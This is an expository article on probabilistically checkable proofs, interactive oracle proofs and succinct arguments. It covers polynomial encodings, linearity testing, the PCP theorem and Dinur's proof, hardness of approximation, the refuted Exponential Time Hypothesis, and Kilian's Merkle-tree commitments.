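# Probabilistically checkable proofs, interactive oracle proofs and succinct arguments: checking a long computation by reading a few positions

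## Why sampling an ordinary proof fails and an encoded one can work

Probabilistically checkable proofs, interactive oracle proofs and succinct arguments are methods for checking a long computation without repeating it. A powerful party that nobody needs to trust runs the computation and writes a proof in a special format. A much weaker party reads a few randomly chosen places in the proof, or exchanges short messages about it, then accepts or rejects the result. The methods grew out of complexity theory and cryptography in the 1980s and early 1990s, and were long of only theoretical interest. A naive implementation would have taken trillions of years to produce a proof for even a very short computation, according to *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023), the textbook from which this section takes most of its definitions. Proving now takes little enough computation that cryptographic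 systems, including public blockchains, use such proofs. Researchers who study AI oversight also draw on the theory, because a person judging a very long AI output is in much the same position as the weaker party.

In *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991) imagined one reliable PC monitoring a group of supercomputers that run powerful but unreliable software on untested hardware. Their hardest example was a large tape said to contain the correct output of a huge computation. Running the computation again would take a lot of computation and could miss a systematic error in the implementation, because the same error would recur.

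### The claim and the two parties

A *prover* claims that a certain program, run on a certain input, halted after N steps with a certain output, and supplies evidence for the claim. A *verifier* has to decide whether to believe it, but can do far fewer than N steps of work. The obvious evidence is a full record of the run, with one line per step describing the state of the machine. This record is a *witness*, meaning data that makes the claim checkable. Anyone with enough time can confirm that the first line matches the input, that each later line follows from the one before it by the rules of the program, and that the last line contains the output.

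Because the verifier chooses at random what to look at, its verdict can be wrong, and two probabilities describe how often. *Completeness* is the probability that an honest prover convinces the verifier of a true claim, which is 1 in nearly all the systems in use. *Soundness* is measured by the *soundness error*, the highest probability with which any cheating prover gets a false claim accepted. Both probabilities are over the verifier's coin tosses, so the guarantee does not depend on how honest provers tend to be. Thaler's definition tolerates an error of one third, which is only a convention. Repeating a check k times with fresh randomness, and rejecting if any repetition fails, reduces a soundness error of s to s^k. Cryptographers often want a soundness error of 2^-128, or 128 bits of security.

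In the field's strict sense, a *proof* is sound against any prover, however much computing power it has, while an *argument* is sound only against provers with bounded computing power, which theorists usually formalise as a running time polynomial in the size of the input. Convincing evidence for a false claim may exist in an argument, but finding it would mean breaking a cryptographic tool, such as a hash function, and designers assume that no realistic prover can do this. The main benefit of accepting this weaker guarantee is brevity, because cryptography lets a prover vouch for a very long proof without sending it.

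### Sampling the plain record

Suppose a prover wants to report a false output. It runs the program correctly up to step 600,000, changes one stored value to produce that output, and runs the remaining steps correctly. Every line in the record except one follows from the line before it. If the record has N lines and a verifier picks k different lines at random, checking each against the line before it, the probability of finding the bad line is k/N. For a record of a million lines and a sample of 100, that is 1 in 10,000. To have an even chance of finding the bad line, the verifier must check 500,000 lines.

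Repeating the check does not solve the problem. The 100-line check has a soundness error of 0.9999, and reducing it to 2^-128 would take about 887,000 independent repetitions. The verifier would have to read about 89 million lines in total, while the whole record has only one million.

Logical formulas have the same weakness as computer runs. Sudan (2009), in *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*, makes the same calculation for formulas made of many clauses with three variables each. The witness is an assignment of true or false to every variable, and the verifier reads the three values that one random clause depends on. Some formulas that no assignment can satisfy have assignments that satisfy every clause but one. With n clauses, the check then finds the violated clause with probability about 1/n, and k repetitions improve this only by a factor of about k. The same problem applies to written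 mathematics, because the statement that an assertion has a formal proof of at most a given length translates into a formula of this kind. Reading the clauses in order does not help, because, as the lecture notes *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) point out, the violated clause may be the last one checked.

Sampling works well when errors are common. If one line in a hundred were wrong, a random sample of 100 lines would include a wrong one about 63% of the time, and a sample of 500 would do so more than 99% of the time, however long the record. The verifier therefore needs a format in which any attempt to support a false claim leaves errors in a sizeable fraction of all positions. Such formats exist, and by the PCP theorem the best of them let the verifier read only a constant number of bits. Most such formats rely on an elementary fact about polynomials.

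### Polynomials that differ almost everywhere

The arithmetic takes place in a *finite field*, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero) by the usual rules. The integers modulo a prime p are the standard example. Modulo 11, 7 + 8 is 4, and since 3 × 4 is 1, dividing by 3 means multiplying by 4. Because the field is finite, its numbers never grow beyond a fixed size, and the verifier can pick one uniformly at random.

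A nonzero polynomial of degree d over a field has at most d roots. If r is a root, then (x − r) is a factor, and dividing it out lowers the degree by one. Any other root must be a root of the quotient, because a product in a field is zero only if one of its factors is. The degree can drop at most d times, so there are at most d roots. If P and Q are different polynomials of degree at most d, then P − Q is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, and its roots are the points where P and Q agree. So P and Q agree on at most d points, however large the field.

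To use this, the prover treats its data as the values of a polynomial. Through any n values at the points 0, 1, …, n − 1 there passes exactly one polynomial of degree at most n − 1, and the encoding lists the values of that polynomial at many more points. Thaler works an example modulo 11 with the data (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0), which differ only in the last entry:

| Point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
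|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding of (2, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Encoding of (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Each row still begins with the original data. The polynomials have degree at most 2, so they can agree at no more than two points. They agree at 0 and 1, so they differ at the other nine. Comparing one random entry therefore reveals the difference one time in three with the original triples and nine times in eleven with the encodings.

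A nonzero polynomial in several variables can have far more roots than its degree, but the roots are still a small fraction of all points. For example, xy has degree 2, and modulo 11 it is zero at 21 of the 121 points (x, y), those where x or y is zero. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma bounds this fraction in general. If a nonzero polynomial has total degree at most d, and we pick each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set S of field elements, the polynomial is zero with probability at most d/|S|. For xy the bound is 2/11, or 22 points in 121.

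The proof is by induction on the number of variables. We write the polynomial in powers of its first variable and let i be the highest power that occurs. The coefficient of that power is a nonzero polynomial in the other variables, of degree at most d − i, so by induction it vanishes at a random choice with probability at most (d − i)/|S|. If it does not vanish, fixing the other variables leaves a one-variable polynomial of degree i. This has at most i roots, so a random value of the first variable is a root with probability at most i/|S|. Adding the two bounds shows that the original polynomial vanishes with probability at most d/|S|.

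Amireddy, Behera and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem*, trace results of this kind back to Ore in 1922 and regard them as the crucial reason low-degree polynomials are so useful for building checkable proofs. Using more variables keeps the degree down. A million entries on a line need a polynomial of degree up to 999,999 and a field with more elements than that. Arranged in a cube with sides of 100, the same entries fit a three-variable polynomial of total degree at most 297. Over the integers modulo 1,009, the polynomials for two different cubes agree at fewer than 30% of points. The drawback is that a table of all the values of such a polynomial has about a billion entries.

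### Codes, distance and rate

In coding theory, the *distance* between two strings of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ, and the relative distance is that number as a fraction of the length. An *error-correcting code* turns each message into a longer string, its codeword, so that any two codewords are far apart. In the *Reed–Solomon code*, which the table uses, each codeword consists of the values of a low-degree polynomial in one variable at a fixed list of points. Engineers use such codes to correct errors in data from scratched discs and noisy channels, but the protocols in Thaler's book use them only because they turn a small difference between two messages into a large one between their codewords.

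The *rate* of a code is the length of the message divided by the length of the codeword. If a Reed–Solomon code turns n entries into m, two different codewords agree in at most n − 1 positions, so their relative distance is at least 1 − (n − 1)/m, slightly more than one minus the rate. Encoding a record of a million entries at four million points gives a rate of 1/4. The codewords of two different records then differ in more than three quarters of their positions, so the probability that they agree at ten random positions is below one in a million. If the unencoded records differ in only one entry, ten random entries include it with probability 1 in 100,000. A lower rate gives more distance, but the prover must compute a longer string.

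### What a verifier needs besides the code

Comparing two codewords requires having both, but the verifier of a long computation has no correct record to compare with. If it had one, it would not need the prover. It can sometimes check the result anyway, as in an algorithm that Freivalds published in 1977. A prover supplies a matrix C that it claims is the product of two n × n matrices A and B. In Thaler's version, the verifier picks a random field element r, forms the vector x = (1, r, r², …, r^(n−1)), and checks whether Cx equals A(Bx). If a row of C has even one wrong entry, the two results for that row are different polynomials in r of degree at most n − 1, so they agree for at most n − 1 values of r. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the check takes about three million multiplications, compared with a billion to compute the product by the schoolbook method. However, the verifier still has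 to read all of C, and the saving comes from the special structure of matrix multiplication.

For arbitrary programs, all the constructions combine an encoding with *local rules* of correctness that each involve only a few entries of the record, and with a prover that *commits* to its answers before it receives the questions.

Checking that each line follows from the one before it requires reading only those two lines. But a step may also read a value that the program stored in memory half a million steps earlier. Babai and colleagues therefore record in each line its own time and the time of the last access to the same memory cell. They then sort one copy of the record by the first number and another by the second, so that comparing the copies puts any two contradictory lines side by side.

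Local rules define what counts as an error, but they make a single error easy to detect only when they are applied to polynomials. If T is the polynomial that passes through the lines of the record, the rule linking each line to the next becomes an equation in T(x) and T(x + 1) that must hold at every step x. Moving everything to one side gives a polynomial C that must be zero at every step. This is true exactly when C is a multiple of Z, the polynomial whose roots are the steps, so the prover can supply the quotient Q. If even one line breaks the rule, no such quotient exists. Whatever low-degree polynomial the prover offers as Q, C and QZ are then different polynomials, and in a large enough field their values will almost certainly differ at a random x.

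All of this assumes that the prover's strings are codewords, but a cheating prover can send any string. The verifier cannot rule out a single wrong entry by reading a few positions, for the same reason that it could not find one bad line in a million. Beame and Re (2004) observe in the lecture notes *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* that the verifier only needs to establish that the string is close to a codeword. A *proximity test* does this by rejecting, with good probability, strings that are far from every codeword. If a string lies within half the minimum distance of some codeword, no other codeword is as close, so the verifier can treat that codeword as the record the prover submitted.

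Babai and colleagues require the claim to be encoded as well as the proof, because a verifier with no time to read a large input could otherwise receive a flawless proof about an input that differs from the real one in a single bit. The entry *Holographic proof* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives the same reason.

The prover must commit to its record before the verifier asks anything, because the analysis assumes one fixed string. If the verifier asks for lines 4,017 and 4,018 of the plain record, a prover that has not committed can invent two lines that fit together, and it can do the same for every later pair. Each check then passes, although no single record contains all the answers. Sudan describes the required prover as one that writes a table of answers to every possible question in advance and sticks to it, even when the questions so far suggest that another answer would serve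 it better.

A written proof string has this property automatically if the prover cannot alter it once the questions begin. When the prover is a running program, Babai and colleagues propose that the verifier choose one of its questions at random and send it to a separate copy of the program that has received none of the others. The verifier rejects if the answers differ, and repeats this check several times. A more efficient method uses cryptography and turns the proof into an argument. Before any questions, the prover sends a short hash that ties it to the entire string.

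## The PCP theorem: a proof checked in a constant number of places

Any claim with a reasonably short conventional proof also has a proof string that a verifier can check by reading a fixed number of bits, which does not grow with the length of the conventional proof. This is the PCP theorem, which five researchers completed in 1992, building on earlier work by several groups. In symbols, NP = PCP(O(log n), O(1)), where n is the length of the claim.

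NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a witness that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by some power of n. One such problem is deciding whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment. The right side of the equation describes a verifier. *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification* (Dinur, 2007) defines the first parameter as the number of random bits the verifier uses and the second as the number of bits it reads from the proof string. If the claim is true, some proof string makes the verifier accept every time. If the claim is false, the verifier rejects every string with probability at least one half. The equation amounts to a second definition of NP, which is why Arora's survey is titled *How NP Got a New Definition*.

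The number of random bits limits the length of the string. A verifier that tosses r coins has 2^r possible runs, and if each run reads q positions, at most q × 2^r positions can ever be read. With r = c log₂ n this is q × n^c, so O(log n) random bits keep the string polynomial in length. Beame and Re use the same count to prove the easier half of the theorem, that every problem with such proof strings is in NP. The harder half is the converse, that every problem in NP has such proof strings. For the easier half, an ordinary program can take the whole string as its witness, go through all n^c runs and confirm that the verifier accepts in each.

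Repeating the check 128 times reduces the soundness error to 2^-128, and the verifier reads 128q bits of the proof. Because q does not grow with n, that number is the same for a computation of a million steps or a trillion. The verifier still reads the claim itself, unless the claim is encoded too.

A proof does not have to be a sequence of deductions. Radhakrishnan and Sudan (2006), in *On Dinur's Proof of the PCP Theorem*, give an example that they credit to Joe Kilian. Given any assertion and a limit of 10,000 pages on its proof, a program can quickly compute three enormous integers N, L and U such that N has a divisor between L and U exactly when a proof within the limit exists. Such a divisor is as valid a proof as a written one, but it is just as fragile, since one wrong digit ruins it. For a proof to be checkable in a few places, its format must also spread errors out.

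### From several provers to one string

The theorem grew out of interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions a prover over several rounds. Beame and Re point out that a single table could hold the prover's best reply to every possible sequence of questions. The table would be exponentially long, but the verifier would look up only the few entries its questions lead to.

Questioning several provers who cannot communicate holds them to fixed answers, much as a written table would. Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed that a polynomial-time verifier can check exactly the problems in NEXP this way, where NEXP is the class of problems whose witnesses may be exponentially long. In PCP notation, PCP(poly(n), poly(n)) = NEXP. The verifier can therefore check a witness even though it has time to read only a tiny part of it.

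Their witness is a truth assignment to 2^n variables, each named by n bits. The proof string lists the values, over a larger field, of a polynomial that extends this assignment and has degree at most 1 in each of its n variables. The verifier tests that the list is close to such a polynomial. It also runs an interactive protocol, reading the replies from the string, to confirm that the assignment satisfies every clause of an exponentially long formula.

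Several groups then adapted the method from exponentially long witnesses to witnesses of polynomial length. Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy obtained proofs of nearly linear length that can be checked with a number of queries polynomial in log n. Feige, Goldwasser, Lovász, Safra and Szegedy discovered that such proofs imply limits on approximation algorithms, which gave researchers a strong reason to reduce the number of queries further. Arora and Safra reduced the number, and Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy then brought it to a constant.

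Their proof is notoriously hard to follow. Lance Fortnow, who co-authored two of the papers that led to it, admits in his blog post *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he gave up on fully understanding it. He names Dinur's later proof as the most famous example of a better version.

### A constant number of queries to an exponentially long string

A weaker form of the theorem, with constant queries but exponentially long proof strings, can be proved using only arithmetic on bits. Harsha and Cotter's *NP ⊆ PCP [poly, O(1)]* gives a construction that uses O(n²) random bits. The algebraic proof of the full theorem uses this construction as a component.

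All arithmetic is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. The claim to be proved is that a given system of quadratic equations in the bits u1, …, un has a solution. We can translate every claim in NP into this form by expressing the checking program as a circuit and writing an equation for each gate. An AND gate with inputs x and y and output z becomes xy + z = 0, and a NOT gate with input x and output z becomes x + z = 1. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, each variable ui equals ui·ui, so we can write the left side of every equation as a sum of products ui·uj.

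An honest prover takes a solution u and writes two tables:

- The first table, f, has an entry for every string x of n bits. The entry f(x) is the sum of those ui for which xi = 1.
- The second table, g, has an entry for every n × n grid C of bits. The entry g(C) is the sum of those products ui·uj for which the bit of C in row i and column j is 1.

Each table is a codeword of the *Hadamard code*, which encodes a message by listing the sums of all subsets of its bits. The codewords of two different messages differ in exactly half of their positions. The left side of any equation in the system is a single entry of g.

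The assignment (1, 0) solves the equations u1·u2 = 0 and u1 + u2 = 1. Its first table has 4 entries, which are 0, 0, 1, 1 at the positions 00, 01, 10 and 11. Its second table has 16 entries, one for each 2-by-2 grid of bits. Each entry equals the top left bit of its grid, because u1·u1 is the only product equal to 1.

**Testing for linearity.** The verifier first tests whether both tables are close to codewords. The codewords are exactly the *linear* tables, those with f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y, where x + y means adding bit by bit. The verifier picks x and y at random, reads the three entries and checks the equation. The lecture notes *Notes on Complexity Theory* state that if a table differs from every linear table in at least a fraction ε of its entries, the test rejects it with probability at least ε. Suppose the prover changes the last entry of the small table, giving 0,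 0, 1, 0. The nearest linear tables differ from it in one entry out of four, and the test rejects it for 6 of the 16 possible pairs (x, y).

An elementary argument proves a slightly weaker bound. Let δ be the probability that the test fails, and suppose that δ is below 1/6. Define h(x) as the majority value of f(x + y) + f(y) over all y. If f(x) differs from h(x), then f(x + y) + f(y) differs from f(x) for at least half of all y, so the test fails at least half the time when it picks that x. Therefore f and h differ on at most a fraction 2δ of positions.

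It remains to show that h is linear. Two random votes on the same x, from y and z, are equal unless f(y) + f(z) or f(x + y) + f(x + z) differs from f(y + z). Each of these events has probability δ, so the votes agree with probability at least 1 − 2δ, and the majority at every x has at least that share. Now take any x and y and a random z. With probability at least 1 − 6δ, which is more than zero, all three of these equations hold:

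- h(x) = f(x + z) + f(z)
- h(y) = f(x + y + z) + f(x + z)
- h(x + y) = f(x + y + z) + f(z)

Adding the first two gives the third, so h(x) + h(y) = h(x + y). Since neither side depends on z, the equation holds for every x and y.

**Self-correction.** A table that passes may still have a small fraction of wrong entries, and a cheating prover would put them where the verifier needs to look. To find the value at a particular x, the verifier therefore picks a random r, reads f(x + r) and f(r), and adds them. Each position is uniformly random on its own, so if 1% of entries are wrong, the corrected value is wrong with probability at most 2%, whatever x is.

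**Checking the products.** The second table might encode a grid W of n² bits that is unrelated to the solution in the first. To test this, the verifier picks random x and y and compares f(x) × f(y) with the entry of g at the grid that has xi·yj in row i and column j. If the prover is honest, both equal the sum of all ui·uj for which xi and yj are both 1. If W differs from the true grid of products, the difference between them is a nonzero grid. Adding the rows of this grid selected by x gives a nonzero row with probability at least 1/2, and adding the bits of a nonzero row selected by y gives 1 with probability 1/2. The verifier therefore detects a wrong W with probability at least 1/4, apart from the small chance of reading a wrong entry.

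**Combining the equations.** Testing the equations one by one would bring back the original problem, because a single violated equation could hide among a million. The verifier instead includes each equation with probability one half, adds up the ones it has chosen and checks the sum with one self-corrected entry of g. If any equation is false, including or omitting it changes whether the sum is true, so the check fails exactly half of the time. The assignment (1, 1) violates both equations in the example:

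| Equations added | Their sum | With (1, 0) | With (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 = 0 | true | true |
| First | u1·u2 = 0 | true | false |
| Second | u1 + u2 = 1 | true | false |
| Both | u1·u2 + u1 + u2 = 1 | true | true |

A prover can still pass this check with (1, 1) by pairing its first table with the second table of (1, 0). All four combinations then hold. But the product check compares (x1 + x2)(y1 + y2) with x1·y1, and the two differ for 6 of the 16 pairs.

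One pass through all the checks reads 12 bits: three for the linearity test on each of the two tables, four for the product check and two for the equations. If either table is more than 1% away from linear, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1% in each pass. If both are within 1% of linear, a false claim fails one of the other checks with much higher probability. So 70 passes, which read 840 bits, reduce the soundness error below one half for any number of variables and equations.

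The drawback is that the string is 2^n + 2^(n²) bits long. For 20 variables this is about 10^120 bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, while an ordinary computer could simply try all of the million or so assignments.

### Shortening the string with polynomials and composition

The Hadamard code lists the values of a polynomial of degree 1, with one variable for each bit of the message. Polynomials of higher degree can encode the same message with far fewer variables. For example, a million bits can be placed at the points of a six-dimensional cube with 10 points per side, and a six-variable polynomial of total degree at most 54 takes those bits as its values at those points. Over the integers modulo 1,009, a table of all the polynomial's values has about 10^18 entries, roughly the cube of the message length. In general, for a message of n bits, a cube with about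 log n points per side and a field whose size is a fixed power of log n keep the table's size polynomial in n and the degree a small fraction of the field size.

For this code, a *low-degree test* replaces the linearity test. In one version, the prover also lists, for every plane in the space, a two-variable polynomial meant to match the table on that plane. The verifier picks a random plane and a random point on it, then compares the polynomial's value at that point with the table's. If the values agree often, a single low-degree polynomial matches most of the table.

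The verifier must also confirm that the rules of the computation hold at every point of the cube. It turns this into a claim about the sum of a polynomial over the cube, which it checks with the *sum-check protocol*. The prover sums over every variable except the first and sends the resulting polynomial in that variable. The verifier checks that this polynomial's values, added over the first variable's range in the cube, equal the claimed total. It then replaces the first variable with a random field element, which leaves a claim about a sum over one variable fewer. After they have done this for every variable, only the value at a single random point remains to be checked, and the verifier looks it up in the table. In a PCP, the proof string contains the prover's replies for every possible choice of random elements.

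Done directly, this takes a number of queries that grows with log n. To group these queries, the verifier draws a low-degree curve through all the points it wants to read. The proof string contains the values along each such curve as one block, and the verifier checks the block against the main table at a random point of the curve. The verifier then reads a constant number of blocks, but the length of each block in bits is still polynomial in log n.

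*Composition*, which Arora and Safra introduced, removes the need to read the blocks. Once the verifier has tossed its coins, its decision is a small computation on a few blocks. The string can contain a second, inner PCP for the claim that this computation accepts, and an inner verifier checks it by reading a few bits. With an inner PCP of the same kind, the number of bits drops from a power of log n to a power of log log n. The claim is then small enough to use the Hadamard construction as the next inner PCP, because even an exponentially long proof of it is shorter than n. This last composition reduces the number of bits the verifier reads to a constant.

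Each outcome of the outer verifier's coins has its own inner proof, and a cheating prover could assume different contents for the same block in different inner proofs. To prevent this, the inner verifier also reads a few bits of the encoded blocks and rejects if the blocks are far from encoding any contents the outer verifier would accept. A proof with this property is a *PCP of proximity*. *3-Query RLDCs are Strictly Stronger than 3-Query LDCs* (2025), a paper on codes, starts from a PCP of proximity that works for any circuit. If the input differs in a fraction η of its positions from every input the circuit accepts, at least a fraction ρη of the verifier's possible checks fail, where ρ is a fixed positive constant.

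### Dinur's proof by gap amplification

The algebraic proof creates a large fraction of errors in one step and then reduces the number of queries. Dinur's proof starts with a problem in which errors may be very rare and makes them more common over many small rounds, without using polynomials over large fields.

The proof works with *constraint graphs*, in which every vertex takes a value from a finite alphabet and every edge carries a rule about the values at its two ends. Colouring a graph with three colours so that neighbours always differ is an example, and an NP-complete one, meaning that every problem in NP translates into it. The *unsat value* is the smallest fraction of edges that any assignment leaves violated. It is zero if a valid colouring exists. If none exists, it may be as low as one over the number of edges, which makes random sampling as hopeless here as it is with the plain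 record of a computation. One round at least doubles this value, until it reaches a fixed constant, and enlarges the graph by at most a constant factor. The round has three steps:

1. *Preprocessing* gives every vertex the same number d of edges and adds edges with empty rules, so that the graph becomes an *expander*, in which short random walks spread out quickly. The unsat value falls by at most a constant factor.
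2. *Powering* replaces the edges with walks of t steps, for some constant t. Each vertex now states a value for itself and for every vertex within about t/2 steps. The new rule for a walk demands that the statements at its two ends agree wherever they overlap and that they satisfy all the old rules between the vertices they cover.
3. *Composition* replaces each new rule with a small system of rules over a fixed alphabet, using an inner proof of the kind described above.

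Powering makes errors more common because a longer walk has more chances of meeting a violated edge, and in an expander the violated edges cannot all lie in a region that walks rarely reach. However, the new statements may contradict one another, and Dinur's analysis guarantees growth by a factor of only about √t rather than t. The designer can choose the constant t large enough for this growth to outweigh the losses in the other two steps.

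Without composition, the alphabet would grow very quickly. Even with three colours, ten edges at each vertex and walks of four steps, a vertex could take up to 3^100 values. Each rule still has constant size, so even a very inefficient inner proof multiplies the size of the graph by only a constant.

A graph with a million edges needs at most about 20 doublings. If each round enlarges a graph of size n by a factor of C, then log₂ n rounds enlarge it by a factor of n^(log₂ C), which is polynomial in n. The proof string assigns a value to each vertex of the last graph, and the verifier checks the rule on one random edge. Repeating this check a constant number of times reduces the soundness error to one half.

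### Fewer queries and shorter strings

The constant could originally be very large. Radhakrishnan and Sudan report an estimate that the 1992 verifier read about a million bits for an error of one half. The number of bits is meaningful only for a fixed error, because three bits are always enough if the verifier may accept false claims with probability close to 1. Håstad later showed that three bits suffice for an error barely above one half. One version of his verifier only adds the three bits modulo 2 and compares the sum with an expected value. This version must occasionally reject honest proofs. If it never did, checking a claim would reduce to deciding whether a set of linear equations has a solution, which can be done in polynomial time by Gaussian elimination.

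The proof string also became shorter. The 1992 strings were polynomial in the length of the ordinary witness. By the early 2000s, researchers could achieve either constant queries or strings of length n × polylog(n), where polylog(n) is a fixed power of log n, but not both. Dinur achieved both by starting from a short PCP by Ben-Sasson and Sudan whose unsat value was already 1/polylog(n). Amplifying this value to a constant takes only about log log n rounds, which lengthen the string by another polylogarithmic factor.

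Most recently, researchers have also sought a small error without extra queries. Repeating a check reduces the error but multiplies the number of queries, and many applications need a verifier that reads exactly two symbols from a finite alphabet. In *parallel repetition*, each new symbol contains the answers to t old questions. Raz proved that the error then falls exponentially in t, but the size of the system rises from n to n^t. Dinur's amplification increases the size much less, but Bogdanov proved that it cannot reduce the error below one half. Moshkovitz and Raz achieved small errors by another method with strings of length n × 2^Θ(√log n), which grows faster than n × polylog(n).

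Bafna, Minzer and Vyas (2024), in *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX*, closed this gap. For every constant error δ > 0, they construct a PCP of length n × (log n)^C with two queries and an alphabet of constant size, where C depends on δ. They use a sparse form of parallel repetition in which the prover states values for groups of variables and the verifier checks that two overlapping groups agree. A million variables have more than 10^53 groups of ten, too many to write down. Instead, they use a small family of groups that can replace the full set. It comes from a *high-dimensional expander*, a sparse network whose groups overlap in a very regular way.

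The rules of an arbitrary problem can link vertices that are not neighbours in such a network. Bafna and colleagues solved this with a method from distributed computing. They treat a rule between two distant vertices as a message to be routed through the network, and they design routes on which nearly all messages arrive even if an adversary corrupts a small fraction of the links. Composition then shrinks the alphabet. The exponent C is fixed but can be large, and the interactive oracle proofs behind today's practical systems avoid much of the overhead of a single-string PCP.

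### Hardness of approximation

The PCP theorem is equivalent to a statement about optimisation. Arnon, Chiesa and Yogev (2023) describe the translation in *Hardness of Approximation for Stochastic Problems via Interactive Oracle Proofs*. For a given PCP verifier and claim, each position of the proof string becomes a variable, and each outcome of the verifier's coins becomes a constraint on the few variables the verifier would read. The constraint holds exactly when the verifier would accept. With O(log n) random bits there are only polynomially many constraints, so a program can write them all down. If the claim is true, some assignment satisfies every constraint, and if it is false, no assignment satisfies more than half. An algorithm that could estimate the largest satisfiable fraction well enough to tell these cases apart would decide the claim, so such estimation is NP-hard, meaning at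 least as hard as every problem in NP. Conversely, if every problem in NP translates into constraints with this gap, a proof string can consist of an assignment, and the verifier checks one random constraint.

Before the theorem, nobody knew why some NP-complete problems were easy to approximate and others were not. Håstad determined exactly how well some of them can be approximated. In a formula whose clauses each contain three different variables, a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, since only one of the eight settings of three variables violates a given clause. Håstad proved that, for any ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas of this kind from those in which no assignment satisfies more than a 7/8 + ε fraction of the clauses. Random guessing is therefore essentially the best polynomial-time method, unless P = NP.

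Proofs that OpenAI published in October 2026 settled many of the remaining cases. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns constraints on pairs of variables where the value of either variable determines the other. The conjecture states that it is NP-hard to tell systems in which nearly all such constraints can hold together from systems in which hardly any can. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), its main consequence is that for a whole range of problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming, a standard optimisation technique. Other proofs in the release obtain some of these limits directly. One shows that for Vertex Cover, the problem of finding the fewest vertices that touch every edge of a graph, it is NP-hard to guarantee a solution within any factor below two of the minimum. These direct proofs build on established PCP results,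 according to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the release.

### Bounds that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The PCP theorem and the NP-hardness results above are unconditional, but NP-hardness rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, and only if P ≠ NP. To estimate how long an approximation must take, researchers also assume the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, the hypothesis that every algorithm for deciding whether a formula with n variables and three variables per clause is satisfiable needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero. Shorter PCPs give stronger lower bounds under this assumption. If the translation into a gap problem squares the size, a lower bound of 2^(cn) for the formula gives only about 2^(c√N) for a gap problem of size N. The translation by Bafna and colleagues increases the size by only logarithmic factors. Assuming the hypothesis,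 they concluded that beating the ratio 7/8 takes time at least 2^(n/(log n)^C), for some constant C.

In October 2026 the hypothesis turned out to be false. OpenAI published an algorithm whose running time, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is 2^O(n log log n/√log n) up to a polynomial factor. The exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis independently. Both results have formal proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

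The refutation does not affect practical computing. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, with OpenAI's parameters, the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

The approximation bounds have lost their support, but, as Computational Complexity stresses, the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true. For any C of at least one half, the new algorithm is too slow to contradict the bound of Bafna and colleagues. The same short PCP would also give a lower bound of the same form for approximation, with a larger power of log n in the exponent, under the weaker assumption that deciding formulas of size n takes 2^(n/(log n)^A) steps for some constant A.

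## Kilian's and Micali's arguments: committing to a proof too long to send

A PCP verifier reads only a few bits, but it relies on a complete string that the prover can no longer change. Sending the whole string would remove the advantage of reading so little of it, because the string is longer than the ordinary witness. Micali (2000) notes in *Computationally Sound Proofs* that receiving the string and keeping track of its positions also takes time proportional to its length.

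If the prover keeps the string and answers questions about it without first committing to it, it can invent answers to fit each question. It would then pass Håstad's three-bit check every time.

Kilian (1992), in *A Note on Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Arguments*, showed how a prover can commit to a proof string without sending it. The prover sends a short hash that fixes every position before learning which positions the verifier will read. This was the first *succinct argument*, meaning an argument that takes far less communication than sending the witness. Micali independently discovered essentially the same construction but wrote it up only after Kilian's paper appeared. Kilian's full protocol also hides the witness from the verifier, a property called zero knowledge that plain checking does not need.

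### Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function turns a long input into a short output, for example 32 bytes. Two different inputs with the same output form a *collision*. Collisions must exist, because there are more inputs than outputs, but a function is *collision-resistant* if no efficient algorithm can find one. The best general method for finding a collision is to hash many inputs until two outputs match. For an output of λ bits this takes about 2^(λ/2) attempts, or 2^128 for 32 bytes.

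Hashing the whole string at once would fix it, but to check a single symbol the verifier would then have to obtain the entire string and hash it again. Ralph Merkle's 1979 thesis describes a tree of hashes that avoids this. *Merkle Trees Minimize Verifier Complexity in the ROM* (Christ, Korten and colleagues, 2026) lists Git, Bitcoin and web browsers among the systems that use it. The leaves of the tree are the symbols of the string. The prover hashes neighbouring leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single value remains, the *root*.

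Suppose the string has eight symbols, s0 to s7, and the verifier holds the root and wants to see s3. The prover sends s3 together with three other values: the neighbouring symbol s2, the hash of s0 and s1, and the hash that covers s4 to s7. These three values are the *authentication path* of s3. The verifier then computes:

- a = H(s2, s3)
- b = H(hash of s0 and s1, a)
- c = H(b, hash covering s4 to s7)

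The verifier accepts s3 if c equals the root. If the prover could open the same position to two different symbols, the two computations would start from different inputs and end in the same root. At some step, H would then have given the same output for two different inputs, which is a collision. So a prover that cannot find collisions cannot change its answer.

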